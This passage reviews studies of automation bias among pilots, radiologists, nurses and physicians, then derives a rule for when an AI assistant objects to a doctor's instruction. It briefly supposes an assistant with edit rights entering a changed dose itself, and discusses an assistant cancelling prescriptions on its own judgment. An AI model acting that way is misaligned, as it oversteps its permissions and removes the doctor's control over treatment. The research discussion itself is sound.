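The Detroit and Tiger Moth cases apply most directly to AI assistants, because neither depended on the junior actually knowing more. A doctor who has seen an assistant do well on drug interactions may come to trust it on everything, including which drugs the patient really takes. The Detroit captain asked a general question about experience and got an equally general yes. He would have learned more by asking whether the first officer had ever taxied there in fog. An assistant's answer to a general question about its competence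 may be just as uninformative.

An AI assistant can create confusion over who is in command only if it can act. One with permission to edit prescriptions could go from suggesting a lower dose to entering it, much as the Truckee first officer went from commenting on the speed to reducing it. The doctor might then believe that the original order still stood. Pilots guard against such confusion by announcing every transfer of control, and a hospital could require the doctor's explicit approval before the assistant changes an order.

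People can neglect to monitor any kind of expert, as happened on the *Cosco Busan*. A doctor who cannot verify an assistant's pharmacology can at least check the facts it relies on, such as whether the patient still takes furosemide.

The human cases also involve pressures that an assistant does not face. In *Who's really in charge*, a column for AOPA, an American pilots' association, Richard McSpadden reads the Truckee recording as friction between a younger captain and an older first officer. The NTSB found competition for control but did not attribute it to age. If the captain refused to fly the circle because he did not want to look weak in front of a rival, he might have accepted the same suggestion from software.

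Fatigue and medication impair one person for a time, and colleagues may notice, whereas a fault in an assistant can affect every doctor who uses it on the same day, without any visible sign.

Pilots also share the danger, so a captain has reason to take a first officer's alarm seriously. That danger may also have made the Truckee first officer more willing to reach for the controls. An assistant faces no physical danger, so the doctor has to judge its warning by the evidence it gives and how accurate it has been in the past.

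## How pilots respond to automated warnings that are wrong

Airline pilots have long worked with machines that warn them of danger. In the 1990s Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, two psychologists working with NASA, ran a series of experiments on what people do when such a machine is wrong. Everyone in an experiment faces the same situation, so it can show how many of them err, which accident reports cannot. The participants could also check the machine against other instruments, so it is fairly clear when they should have overruled it.

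### A fire warning with no fire

Mosier, Skitka, Susan Heers and Mark Burdick published the main study of pilots in 1998. Commercial pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco, using displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. On the way, the alerting system gave a false warning of an engine fire. According to Aviation Today, the researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that they could check five other indicators of a fire. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down.

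These pilots shut down the engine even though they knew the right rule. On a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. So they were not acting on a belief that it is safer to lose a good engine than to fly on with a burning one.

In *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, Mosier (2009) recalls that many pilots remembered several other signs of fire that had never appeared, and used them to justify the shutdown. She calls this phantom memory, and she and her colleagues found it again in a 2001 study. She thinks experience can contribute to it by leading pilots to see what they expect to see. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) also cites the 1998 study as finding that experienced pilots made more omission errors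 than inexperienced ones.

Phantom memory makes people's own accounts unreliable evidence of whether they checked a warning. A pilot can sincerely describe evidence that was never there, and a doctor might do the same after accepting an assistant's objection.

Every pilot in the 1998 study had the alerting system, so the study cannot show how many would have shut down the engine without it. Aviation Today mentions a separate experiment in which 25% of the pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of the crews with auto-sensing equipment.

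### Assigned and felt accountability

The researchers also varied how far they held the pilots accountable for their performance, since earlier work had found that accountability reduces many other biases. This made no significant difference. Looking back through the results, however, the researchers found that pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation had checked it more often and made fewer errors. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, describe the same pattern among students and commercial pilots.

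The second finding is a correlation, and a conscientious person may both feel accountable and check the instruments without one causing the other. The first finding comes from an experiment, so it better shows what an employer can achieve. A hospital that simply tells its doctors they are responsible for checking an assistant's advice should not expect much to change.

### What an automated aid adds and what it costs

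*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes five further experiments, all with students. The first tested whether people miss more with an automated aid than without one.

In an experiment by Skitka, eighty undergraduates used a joystick to keep a symbol lined up with a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. They had to press the correct button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point on the map. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. Of the 100 events over eight trials, the aid failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction for another six. Skitka told the students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the gauges and map were always right.

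Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Only one student followed none, and 23% followed all six.

Even so, the aid improved their overall performance. The table gives the average number of events each group handled correctly. The 6.0 comes from subtracting the other two figures from the total.

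| What the aid did | Number of events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Said nothing | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave the wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

With the aid, the students handled about eleven more events correctly where it was right and about six fewer where it was wrong or silent. On average, each failure did about four times as much harm as each success did good. If people kept responding the same way, an aid that failed on about one event in five would leave them no better off than having no aid.

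People adjust to a faulty warning system, at least when its failures are false alarms. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* describes an experiment in which student pilots used an alert for nearby air traffic while doing a tracking task. As the alert gave more false alarms, they complied with it less.

The students in Skitka's experiment did not rubber-stamp every instruction from the aid, but they scored only slightly better than if they had. They responded correctly to 94% of the events where the aid was right, and followed 65% of its wrong instructions. On average they handled 88.67 events correctly, while a student who obeyed every instruction and never checked a gauge would have handled 88. The aid's failures that they caught only slightly outnumbered the mistakes they made when the aid was right.

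### Why excessive trust is not enough to explain it

The students underestimated the aid rather than trusting it too much. On average, they thought it announced about 81% of events and gave the right instruction about 82% of the time, when the true figure for both was 94%.

Their opinion of the aid should not have mattered much. They all remembered that the gauges and map were always accurate, so they could tell the aid was wrong whenever it disagreed with a gauge, whether it was reliable 81% of the time or 99%. Someone who expects an aid to be wrong one time in five also has more reason to check the gauge than someone who expects it to be wrong one time in twenty.

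Trust played some part. Students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions tended to follow fewer of them, with a correlation of −0.44. (Skitka's text describes the opposite relationship, but the correlations in her table are negative.) The strongest link, with a correlation of 0.66, was that students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the map and gauges followed more of its wrong instructions. People can hand a job over to a helper they consider mediocre because it saves effort.

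Students with the aid showed no statistically significant advantage at the joystick task, and they rated the whole experiment as just as difficult. They may have watched the gauges less to save attention for the joystick, which demanded the most, but this had no measurable benefit.

A common proposal is to tell people how accurate their AI assistant is so that they can trust it to the right degree. Accurate figures are useful, but they would have raised these students' opinion of the aid. If people don't check because they have passed on the responsibility, a more accurate estimate of reliability may not get them to check.

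### Partners, prompts and training

Aviation often guards against one person's lapse by adding a second person. Skitka had reason to expect this to help, because people often perform familiar tasks better in front of others. But people also tend to make less effort when they share a task, which psychologists call social loafing.

She gave 144 students much the same flying task, with 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, one student used the joystick and pressed all the buttons. The other helped watch for events and worked through multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

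Skitka also tried three kinds of training. She told some students that they could check the aid against the gauges and map, and others that they must. She told a third group to check and also taught them about omission and commission errors and how to prevent them. Half of the students in the experiment saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid.

The students missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, and none of these measures reduced that number significantly. They followed an average of 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Only the training about errors reduced that number; having a partner and the "Verify" prompt did not. Students who had this training followed 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those told they could check and 3.31 for those told they must.

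The prompt probably failed because it appeared every time, so it didn't show which instructions were wrong. Like the slides that urged the Empire first officer to speak up, the order to verify told people what to do without giving them practice at doing it. The third course did explain how people go wrong, but its students still followed more than two in five of the wrong instructions.

Skitka does not report whether the students who had this training also rejected more of the aid's correct instructions. If the training made them suspicious of all the aid's instructions, they may have replaced some overreliance with underreliance. To rule that out, we would need to know that their acceptance of wrong instructions fell more than their acceptance of correct ones.

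The result for pairs is weaker evidence about real crews, because each pair consisted of two students with a few minutes' practice, one of whom was busy with arithmetic. A companion study at NASA found that automation bias persisted among professional pilots working in pairs, but it had no pilots working alone for comparison. Still, a second person does not automatically provide a second check, because if both people rely on the same machine to keep watch, both can miss its failures.

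### Failing to look, or looking and discounting

People might follow a wrong instruction because they never look at the contrary evidence, or because they look at it but give it too little weight when the instruction comes from a computer. A designer could address the first problem by putting the evidence where people will see it. This would do little to fix the second problem, because they would already have seen the evidence.

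In the last three experiments, Skitka tried to distinguish between these explanations by showing people both sources. In the first, 70 students imagined that they were flying a twin-engine airliner when they heard a bang and smelled smoke. The computer reported that engine 1 was on fire and recommended turning it off, but the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. Each student chose which engine to turn off in 18 versions of this scenario, which varied in the reliability of the computer and gauges and the distance to the nearest airport.

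Skitka scored each choice as +1 if the student followed the computer and −1 if they followed the gauges. The average was 0.01, almost exactly neutral. Students usually followed whichever source was more reliable, and when the two were equally reliable, they showed no significant preference. Skitka concluded that commission errors mostly come from failing to look at the gauges.

The other two experiments involved a car and a nuclear reactor that might be overheating. This time one source called for action and the other indicated that nothing was wrong. The averages were again close to zero, at −0.01 for 69 students and 0.04 for 61. But the students tended to side with whichever source called for action. With the reactor, the average was 0.36 when the computer called for a shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges did. The preference for shutting down was stronger when an overheating reactor might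 release radioactivity. With the car, students favoured pulling over in a safe neighbourhood but showed no preference in a dangerous one.

The false fire warning called for action against a frightening outcome, while the absence of other signs of fire did not call for any action. Some of the pilots may therefore have been responding more to the thought of a fire than to the computer's authority. If so, people may agree with an AI assistant that warns of a serious harm simply because the harm is serious, even when the assistant's evidence is weak.

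Skitka's conclusion is plausible, but her scenarios made the comparison unusually easy. They stated exactly how reliable each source was, which a pilot rarely knows, and the students did not have to fly while they decided. The average scores were neutral, but individuals differed widely. In the airliner scenario, the scores formed two clusters, one favouring the computer and the other the gauges. In the reactor scenario, they were spread fairly evenly across the range. Some people may well discount evidence that conflicts with a computer, even though the average person in these experiments did not.

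Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, in which people do not consult readily available contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, in which they know of that evidence and follow the machine anyway. They give an example from the 2003 Iraq War, when US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Investigators found, they report, that the operators had followed the system's classification of the aircraft as threats despite noticing that some of its displays were incorrect.

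People may also do something between the two, looking at the right reading without taking it in. In later experiments, some operators called up every reading they needed to see that a recommendation was wrong and still followed it. A record of which screens someone opened would therefore not prove that they had considered what was on them.

Pilots do respond to contradictions they notice. In a 2007 study that Mosier describes, pilots who met conflicting information took longer to reach a diagnosis, looked at more information and double-checked more of it. Under time pressure, they searched less thoroughly and diagnosed less accurately. The results fit Skitka's view that the main problem is failing to look, and suggest that people need time to check the evidence as well as access to it.

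### From a cockpit alert to an assistant's objection

*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, applies automation bias to AI systems generally and looks for its causes in users, technical design and organisations. But the experiments with pilots and students used brief alerts about the state of a machine, which participants could compare with a gauge. A language model's objection differs from such an alert in several ways, some of which could strengthen automation bias and others weaken it.

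An objection can include reasons, and in the ibuprofen example the doctor would learn from them what to ask the patient. In this respect an objection may work better than an alert, because it points the doctor to evidence she might not have looked for.

But the assistant also selects that evidence. In Skitka's scenarios, the students got the case for each side from a separate source. A doctor who reads only the assistant's explanation may feel that she has examined the evidence when she has seen only the assistant's account of it. If the explanation leaves out a recent blood test that points the other way, she won't discover the omission by reading more carefully.

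The students had instruments they knew to be infallible, so they were always right to overrule the aid when the two conflicted. Often people have no such standard. A doctor, for example, may face an objection that she cannot verify at the bedside, however vigilant she is. The experiments show that people often fail to check when checking is easy, but they don't establish how people should decide when checking is impossible.

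An objection also comes after the principal has formed a plan. The students had no earlier decision to defend when the aid told them which button to press. A doctor who has already chosen ibuprofen may be reluctant to admit a mistake, so she may resist an objection more than a pilot resists a fire alert. These experiments are therefore a weak basis for predicting how often people will follow objections that are wrong.

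Skitka's results on events that the automated aid failed to flag are a better guide to what happens when the assistant says nothing. The students treated the aid's silence as a sign that nothing was wrong, and they missed these events whether they worked alone or in pairs. Even the training that reduced their commission errors did not help. A doctor whose assistant usually objects to dangerous prescriptions has a similar reason to treat its silence as approval. She then has no explanation to examine and no particular fact to check, and she may skip a part of the chart that she would have read before she had an assistant.

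## How clinicians respond to AI advice that is wrong

Clinicians in experiments with AI advice are closer than pilots to the position of a principal who cannot easily check what an assistant says. A radiologist who doubts an AI's reading of a mammogram can only look at the same image again, without the other instruments a pilot could use to check a fire warning. The experiments also include clinicians with very different levels of skill, so they give some idea of what happens as the skill gap between the person and the assistant widens.

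### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to read, along with suggestions they said came from an AI system. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. Each suggestion was a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks, and 12 of the 50 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category.

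| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gap between the most and least experienced radiologists was less than 3 points when the AI's suggestion was right and about 26 points when it was wrong. A hospital that tested the system only on cases with correct suggestions would have concluded that experience hardly mattered.

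If we extend this pattern, someone who knows far less than the assistant should catch even fewer of its errors. A family doctor looking at the same mammograms would have little knowledge with which to question a confident suggestion. But this is an extrapolation, because Dratsch and colleagues compared radiologists with different levels of experience, not different gaps in knowledge between a reader and an AI.

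A more skilled assistant would also be wrong less often. If inexperienced readers responded the same way to an AI that was wrong in one case in fifty, their average accuracy would be about 78.5%, almost as high as with perfect advice. But about four in five of them would still get that one case wrong.

The simulated AI was wrong about a quarter of the time, and it is hard to say whether this raised or lowered readers' deference. Readers who noticed several mistakes may have become wary, in which case they would defer more to a more reliable system. But the first ten suggestions were all correct, which probably encouraged readers to trust the rest. The researchers also chose what kinds of errors the AI made, whereas a real system might make mistakes that any radiologist would spot, or fail mainly on images that radiologists also find difficult.

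Another limit, which Diagnostic Imaging reports that the researchers acknowledged, is that nobody read the mammograms without AI. The 60-point fall among inexperienced readers therefore combines two effects, because right suggestions may have raised their accuracy above its usual level and wrong ones lowered it. We can write this as:

gap between right and wrong advice = gain from right advice + loss from wrong advice

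Only the loss shows how much harm the wrong advice did compared with having no AI.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a smaller experiment that did include unaided readings. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI and rated how strongly they suspected an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. In some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

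Both experiments suggest that experience protects people from wrong advice, but the amount of protection differed. The very experienced aneurysm readers showed no change, while very experienced radiologists misread most of the mammograms that came with wrong advice. There were so few aneurysm readers at each level of experience that one or two unusually independent people could account for the difference.

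AI can also mislead readers by failing to mark something. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that when an AI missed a cancer, the median share of cancers that readers detected fell from 71% to 39%. Eye tracking showed the readers also looked at these cases less. This fits Skitka's conclusion that people often err because they fail to look, although here the evidence was already on their screens.

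### Physicians trained to question a chatbot

Hospitals might try to prevent such errors by teaching doctors how AI goes wrong. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult their usual references and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers gave half of the physicians the model's original recommendations and the other half a version with errors inserted for three of the six cases.

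The physicians who received flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). They put the correct diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others.

These averages include the three cases where nobody had tampered with the advice. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the gap on those cases would have been about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the gap was probably larger among those who read the bad advice.

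The result shows that doctors were still open to errors after a 20-hour course, even when they were free to ignore the AI. The training may still have helped, since every physician in the trial had taken it and untrained physicians might have done worse. And because no group worked without ChatGPT, part of the gap may again reflect how much the good recommendations helped.

### Agreement that is not deference

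A doctor can give the same wrong answer as an AI without deferring to it. If a patient's symptoms strongly suggest the wrong disease, both may independently diagnose it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of doctors training in breast imaging, did not allow for this and counted any answer that matched the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias. To know how many of those answers the AI caused, we need to know how often doctors would have made the same mistake without seeing its suggestion.

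In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) directly measured how physicians respond to wrong AI advice. Thirteen family physicians from Madrid each held 20 spoken consultations with a computer-simulated patient, using deliberately difficult cases. A diagnostic assistant transcribed every conversation and generated suggestions each time, but the physicians could see them in only 140 of the 260 consultations, chosen at random.

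The table shows how often the physician's first diagnosis matched the assistant's leading suggestion. The totals for right suggestions come from subtracting consultations with wrong suggestions from all consultations in each group.

| Assistant's suggestion | Physician could see it | Physician could not see it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 29 of 51 (57%) | 19 of 47 (40%) | 16 points |
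| Right | 73 of 89 (82%) | 47 of 73 (64%) | 18 points |

Physicians who could see the AI's suggestions agreed with it in more than half of the cases where it was wrong, but they made the same mistakes in 40% of such cases when they had no suggestion. Most of the agreement therefore probably came from the difficulty of the cases rather than deference to the AI.

It may also have come from shared evidence. The assistant knew only what came up in the conversation, so it depended on the doctor to ask the right questions. Suppose a patient is short of breath because of a blood clot in the lung. If the doctor doesn't ask about recent travel and the patient doesn't mention a long flight, the doctor and the assistant will both lack that clue, and both may settle on asthma.

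Seeing a wrong suggestion may have led some physicians to adopt it. After adjustment, agreement with the suggestion was 17 points higher when physicians could see it, but the confidence interval ran from 3 points lower to 37 points higher (p = 0.09). The result is therefore compatible with anything from no deference to a lot.

In the lower row of the table, seeing a suggestion raised agreement by about the same amount whether the suggestion was right or wrong. The physicians agreed more often with right suggestions, but they would have done so without seeing any of them. So a higher rate of agreement with good advice does not by itself prove that people are weighing the advice. The groups are small, though, and the similarity between the two increases could be a coincidence.

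The assistant helped overall because it was right more often than it was wrong. After adjustment, physicians included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations with the assistant, compared with 62% without it. But the unaided physicians could not use reference books or websites, which made the comparison more favorable to the AI. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.

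### Nurses misled on cases they could handle

Clinicians sometimes agree with a wrong AI for reasons other than the case being hard for both of them. In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) describe their experiment with 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. The researchers compared four conditions: no AI, a predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency attention, AI annotations on the patient's vital signs, and both the prediction and the annotations.

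Compared with working without AI, the participants performed 53% to 67% better with the most accurate predictions and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones. These percentages are changes in a performance score, not the share of patients they misjudged.

The algorithm did poorly on some cases that participants without AI handled easily. When participants saw its misleading predictions for those cases, they often mistook emergencies for non-emergencies, and the reverse, even though they had the skill to recognise the AI's mistake.

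Morey and colleagues think the AI's predictions changed how participants assessed the patients. They do not think the participants were lazy or had consciously handed the decision over to the AI. If they are right, the cause is different from the one Skitka's correlations suggested, which was that people off-load responsibility, and reminding a nurse of her responsibility would not undo the change in her assessment.

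Adding annotations to the prediction made no significant difference. Annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect, perhaps because they drew attention to certain data without stating a conclusion. Almost all the participants were students, and the researchers are promoting the testing method they used, so it would be useful for an independent team to repeat the experiment with experienced nurses.

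*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) tested how clinicians respond when they learn of the AI's mistakes as they go. Fifty-nine nurses and nine physicians each worked through 21 short cases, 10 with a correct recommendation and 11 with an incorrect one. After every decision, they found out whether the recommendation had been right and gained or lost points accordingly.

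Participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16% of the correct ones. They noticed some difference in quality, since they trusted the wrong recommendations about 0.8 points less on a seven-point scale, but they often accepted advice they trusted less. Their trust fell only slightly over the 21 cases, even though the feedback showed them that the AI was wrong more than half the time.

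Some of this may be because the participants found the cases difficult. Nurses do not normally diagnose patients on their own, and Choudhury and colleagues did not ask anyone for a diagnosis before showing the recommendation. They recruited participants through a paid online panel and did not verify their professional credentials.

### Doctors who stopped dangerous doses

Intensive-care doctors in London were much better at rejecting bad advice. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician saw six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each patient, the physicians chose doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. They then saw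 doses they believed an AI had recommended, and could revise their own. Finally, they said whether they would stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them automatically.

The recommendation was unsafe for two of the six patients. In one case, it was a large increase in vasopressor for a patient with infected, leaky heart valves who already had high blood pressure. The physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's summary reports that 92% of clinicians rejected unsafe advice, but this figure also counts physicians who would have asked a senior colleague for help. The figure to compare with 29% is 83%, although a senior colleague would probably have stopped the dose too.

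The gap between 83% and 29% shows that the physicians were judging the recommendations and not simply distrusting AI. It is harder to say how many of the safe recommendations they were wrong to stop, because sepsis has no agreed best dose, and the physicians themselves chose widely different doses for the same patient.

This experiment also gave the physicians several advantages. The unsafe doses were extreme, which Festor and colleagues admit could have inflated the share that physicians stopped. The physicians were under no time pressure. The researchers had told them that nobody had yet tested the AI prospectively, which may have made them more careful.

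Eye tracking, which worked for half of the physicians, showed that they looked at the AI's screen more when its advice was unsafe, but spent no more time on its explanations and did not go back to the chart or monitor more often. They probably caught the errors because they already knew the doses were dangerous. Doctors can catch an extreme dose this way, but they have little protection against a plausible mistake in a subject they know less well.

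The nurse also tried up to three times to change each physician's decision about one of the unsafe recommendations. Only two physicians, both junior, switched from stopping the dose to accepting it. Juniors requested a second opinion in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for seniors, so a hospital that lets juniors use such a system might rely on them to ask for help, provided a senior colleague is available.

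Küper and colleagues also found that the 223 dermatologists in their experiment relied little on AI advice. If an assistant knows more than the person it serves, someone who relied on it that little would ignore much of its good advice.

### How rejected advice can still change a decision

A doctor can refuse an AI's recommendation and still move towards it. Researchers measure this movement with the weight of advice:

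weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (AI's answer − first answer)

Suppose a doctor plans to give 10 units of a drug and the AI recommends 50. She thinks 50 is dangerous and rejects it, but settles on 18. She has moved 8 of the 40 units towards the AI's dose, so the weight on its advice is 0.2.

Festor and colleagues found that physicians were good at stopping dangerous doses outright. But when physicians revised their own prescriptions, the weight they gave the AI's advice did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations. Counting only accepted and rejected recommendations would miss how the advice influenced these revisions.

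*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested how AI advice affected the estimates of 28 pathology experts. The experts estimated what percentage of the cells in 20 tissue images were tumour cells, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with estimates from a working AI model. In each round, they had only ten seconds per image for half of the images. In their final estimates, they gave the AI's figure nearly as much weight as their own earlier one (0.44 and 0.55).

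Using the AI made the experts' estimates more accurate on average, but it slightly increased the number of mistakes about whether a sample had enough tumour cells for a common DNA test, which requires at least 25%. Of the 560 estimates that the experts made with the AI, 38 had moved from the correct side of that threshold to the wrong side in line with a wrong AI estimate, and 29 had moved from the wrong side to the correct side in line with a right one.

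The 38 harmful changes amount to 7% of all 560 estimates. This figure can't be compared directly with the mammography results because it isn't the rate at which experts followed wrong advice. The 560 estimates include those where the AI was right and those where the expert was wrong to begin with. The 7% could also overstate the AI's influence, since no group made the second round of estimates without AI and some experts may have changed their minds for other reasons.

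The experts made 19 harmful changes with the time limit and 19 without it. But time pressure made them rely more on the AI, raising their average reliance from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1. Rosbach and colleagues also suggest that time pressure made the harmful changes more severe, because the average error in those cases rose from 19 to 28 percentage points. With so few cases and such widely varying errors, that increase could easily be due to chance.

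### When people are more likely to defer

Low expertise is the best-supported cause of deference. The mammography and aneurysm experiments both support it, and the more experienced pathology experts also relied less on the AI. But Morey and colleagues write that years of experience do not reliably predict who will recover from an AI's mistakes, and in the intensive-care experiment, junior and senior doctors stopped unsafe doses at similar rates. These findings could all be true if skill at the particular task is what protects people. Years of work may be a fair measure of skill at reading mammograms, but even a junior intensive-care doctor can recognise a wildly excessive dose.

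People also seem more likely to defer when they cannot easily check the advice, although the evidence for this comes mostly from comparing different experiments. Radiologists had no independent source for the correct BI-RADS category, while intensive-care doctors could compare an extreme dose with what they knew to be safe. But the intensive-care doctors had also written down their own doses before seeing the AI's, which may have helped them resist its advice, so we can't attribute the whole difference to how easy the errors were to recognise.

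The evidence that earlier correct advice leads clinicians to accept later errors is weaker. People plausibly come to trust a system that has just been right several times. Both the mammography experiment and the one with mostly nurses began with a run of correct suggestions, and in the latter, people who trusted one recommendation more also tended to trust the next one more. But neither experiment included a comparison group that met errors from the start. A proper test would give two groups the same wrong advice after different records of success.

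The results for intensive-care doctors and dermatologists show that clinicians do not always defer to AI. They are less reassuring about an assistant that knows more than the doctor it advises. Such an assistant should rarely recommend a dose that any doctor would recognise as dangerous, so more of its remaining errors will probably be ones that the doctor lacks the knowledge to spot, as with the inexperienced radiologists.

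These experiments also tested AI suggestions, not AI objections to decisions doctors had already made. Researchers have begun to study such objections, including with real patients in Kenyan clinics.

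## Deciding when the assistant should object

When an assistant has evidence that an instruction may be mistaken, it must object or stay silent without knowing for certain. Like a fire alarm, it can give a false warning by objecting to a sound instruction, or fail to warn about a mistaken one. Four numbers describe how such an alarm performs.

- The base rate is the share of instructions that are mistaken.
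- The hit rate is the share of mistaken instructions that the assistant objects to.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of sound instructions that it objects to.
- The share of objections that are right is what the principal sees in daily use. Statisticians call it the positive predictive value.

### How many objections are right

Suppose a doctor gives an assistant 1,000 instructions, of which 50 are mistaken and 950 are sound. The assistant objects to 90% of the mistaken instructions and 5% of the sound ones, so it raises 45 right objections and about 48 wrong ones. Even with this low false-alarm rate, about half of its objections are wrong, because sound instructions are so much more common than mistaken ones.

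The table shows how the same assistant would do with doctors who make mistakes more or less often.

| Instructions that are mistaken | Right objections | Wrong objections | Share of objections that are right | Mistakes among instructions that pass in silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 49.5 | 15% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 45 | 47.5 | 49% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 180 | 40 | 82% | 2.6% |

A careful senior doctor would find this assistant a nuisance, but four out of five of its objections to a struggling novice would be right. Tests can mislead for the same reason. If a hospital tried the assistant on cases in which half the instructions were mistaken, about 95% of its objections would be right. Doctors who then used it on ordinary prescriptions would be disappointed, because fewer of those are mistaken.

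Developers can reduce false alarms by requiring more evidence before the assistant objects, but it will then catch fewer mistakes. A stricter setting might catch 70% of mistakes and object to 1% of sound instructions. If 5% of instructions are mistaken, about 79% of its objections would be right, but 15 of every 50 mistakes would get through instead of 5. Which setting is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does and how the doctor responds to objections.

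### A rule for objecting

To decide about a single instruction, we need six quantities:

- p is the chance that the instruction is mistaken, given everything the assistant knows.
- B is the harm avoided by stopping a mistaken instruction.
- C is the cost of dropping a sound one.
- k is the cost of the principal's attention, which an objection uses up whether it is right or wrong.
- a is the chance that the principal yields to a right objection.
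- b is the chance that the principal yields to a wrong objection.

An objection does good if the instruction is mistaken and the principal yields, so its expected benefit is p·a·B. It does harm if the instruction is sound and the principal drops it anyway, at an expected cost of (1 − p)·b·C. The assistant should object when the benefit is larger than both costs together:

p·a·B > (1 − p)·b·C + k

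Solving for p gives the threshold, the lowest chance of a mistake that justifies an objection:

p > (b·C + k) ÷ (a·B + b·C)

Suppose B is 100, C is 20 and k is 1. If the principal always yields, a and b are both 1 and the threshold is 21 ÷ 120, or 17.5%. If the principal yields to 90% of right objections and 10% of wrong ones, a is 0.9, b is 0.1 and the threshold is 3 ÷ 92, or about 3.3%.

Suppose the assistant puts the chance that the ibuprofen prescription is a mistake at 10%. If the doctor always yields, an objection has an expected benefit of 10 and an expected loss of 19, so the assistant should keep quiet. It should speak up if the doctor weighs objections well, because the expected benefit is then 9 and the expected loss only 2.8.

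The difference arises because an objection to a doctor who always yields is in effect a veto. If the assistant could cancel prescriptions itself, it should do so whenever p·B exceeded (1 − p)·C, which happens when the chance of a mistake is above 16.7%. The threshold for objecting to a doctor who always yields is nearly the same, and differs slightly because objections take up her attention. She still has the right to decide, but in practice the assistant's threshold determines the outcome. A doctor who weighs objections will reject most of the bad ones, so the assistant can mention weaker suspicions to her.

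The next table applies the same values of B, C and k to other principals. The rates in the third row come from the experiment by Choudhury and colleagues. Its participants, mostly nurses, accepted 84% of correct recommendations and half of the wrong ones. They might respond differently to objections than to recommendations.

| How the principal responds | a | b | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always yields | 1 | 1 | 17.5% |
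| Yields to half of objections, right or wrong | 0.5 | 0.5 | 18.3% |
| Yields to most right ones and half of wrong ones | 0.84 | 0.5 | 11.7% |
| Yields to a fifth of objections, right or wrong | 0.2 | 0.2 | 20.8% |
| Weighs objections well | 0.9 | 0.1 | 3.3% |

With these costs, the threshold is at least 16.7% for someone who yields equally often to right and wrong objections, no matter how often they yield. It can be lower only if the person can tell right objections from wrong ones and so yields more often to the right ones.

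The threshold is hard to set from ordinary records because they may not show how well a doctor judges the assistant's objections. If half of the objections are right, a doctor who weighs them well will accept 50% of them, and so will a doctor who tosses a coin. But the assistant should use a threshold of 3.3% for the first doctor and 18.3% for the second.

An assistant might need stronger grounds to object to a principal who knows much less than it does, yet still object to that person more often. Wrong advice misled inexperienced radiologists more often than experienced ones, which suggests that b, and therefore the threshold, is higher for novices. But people who know less also make more mistakes, so more of their instructions will exceed that threshold.

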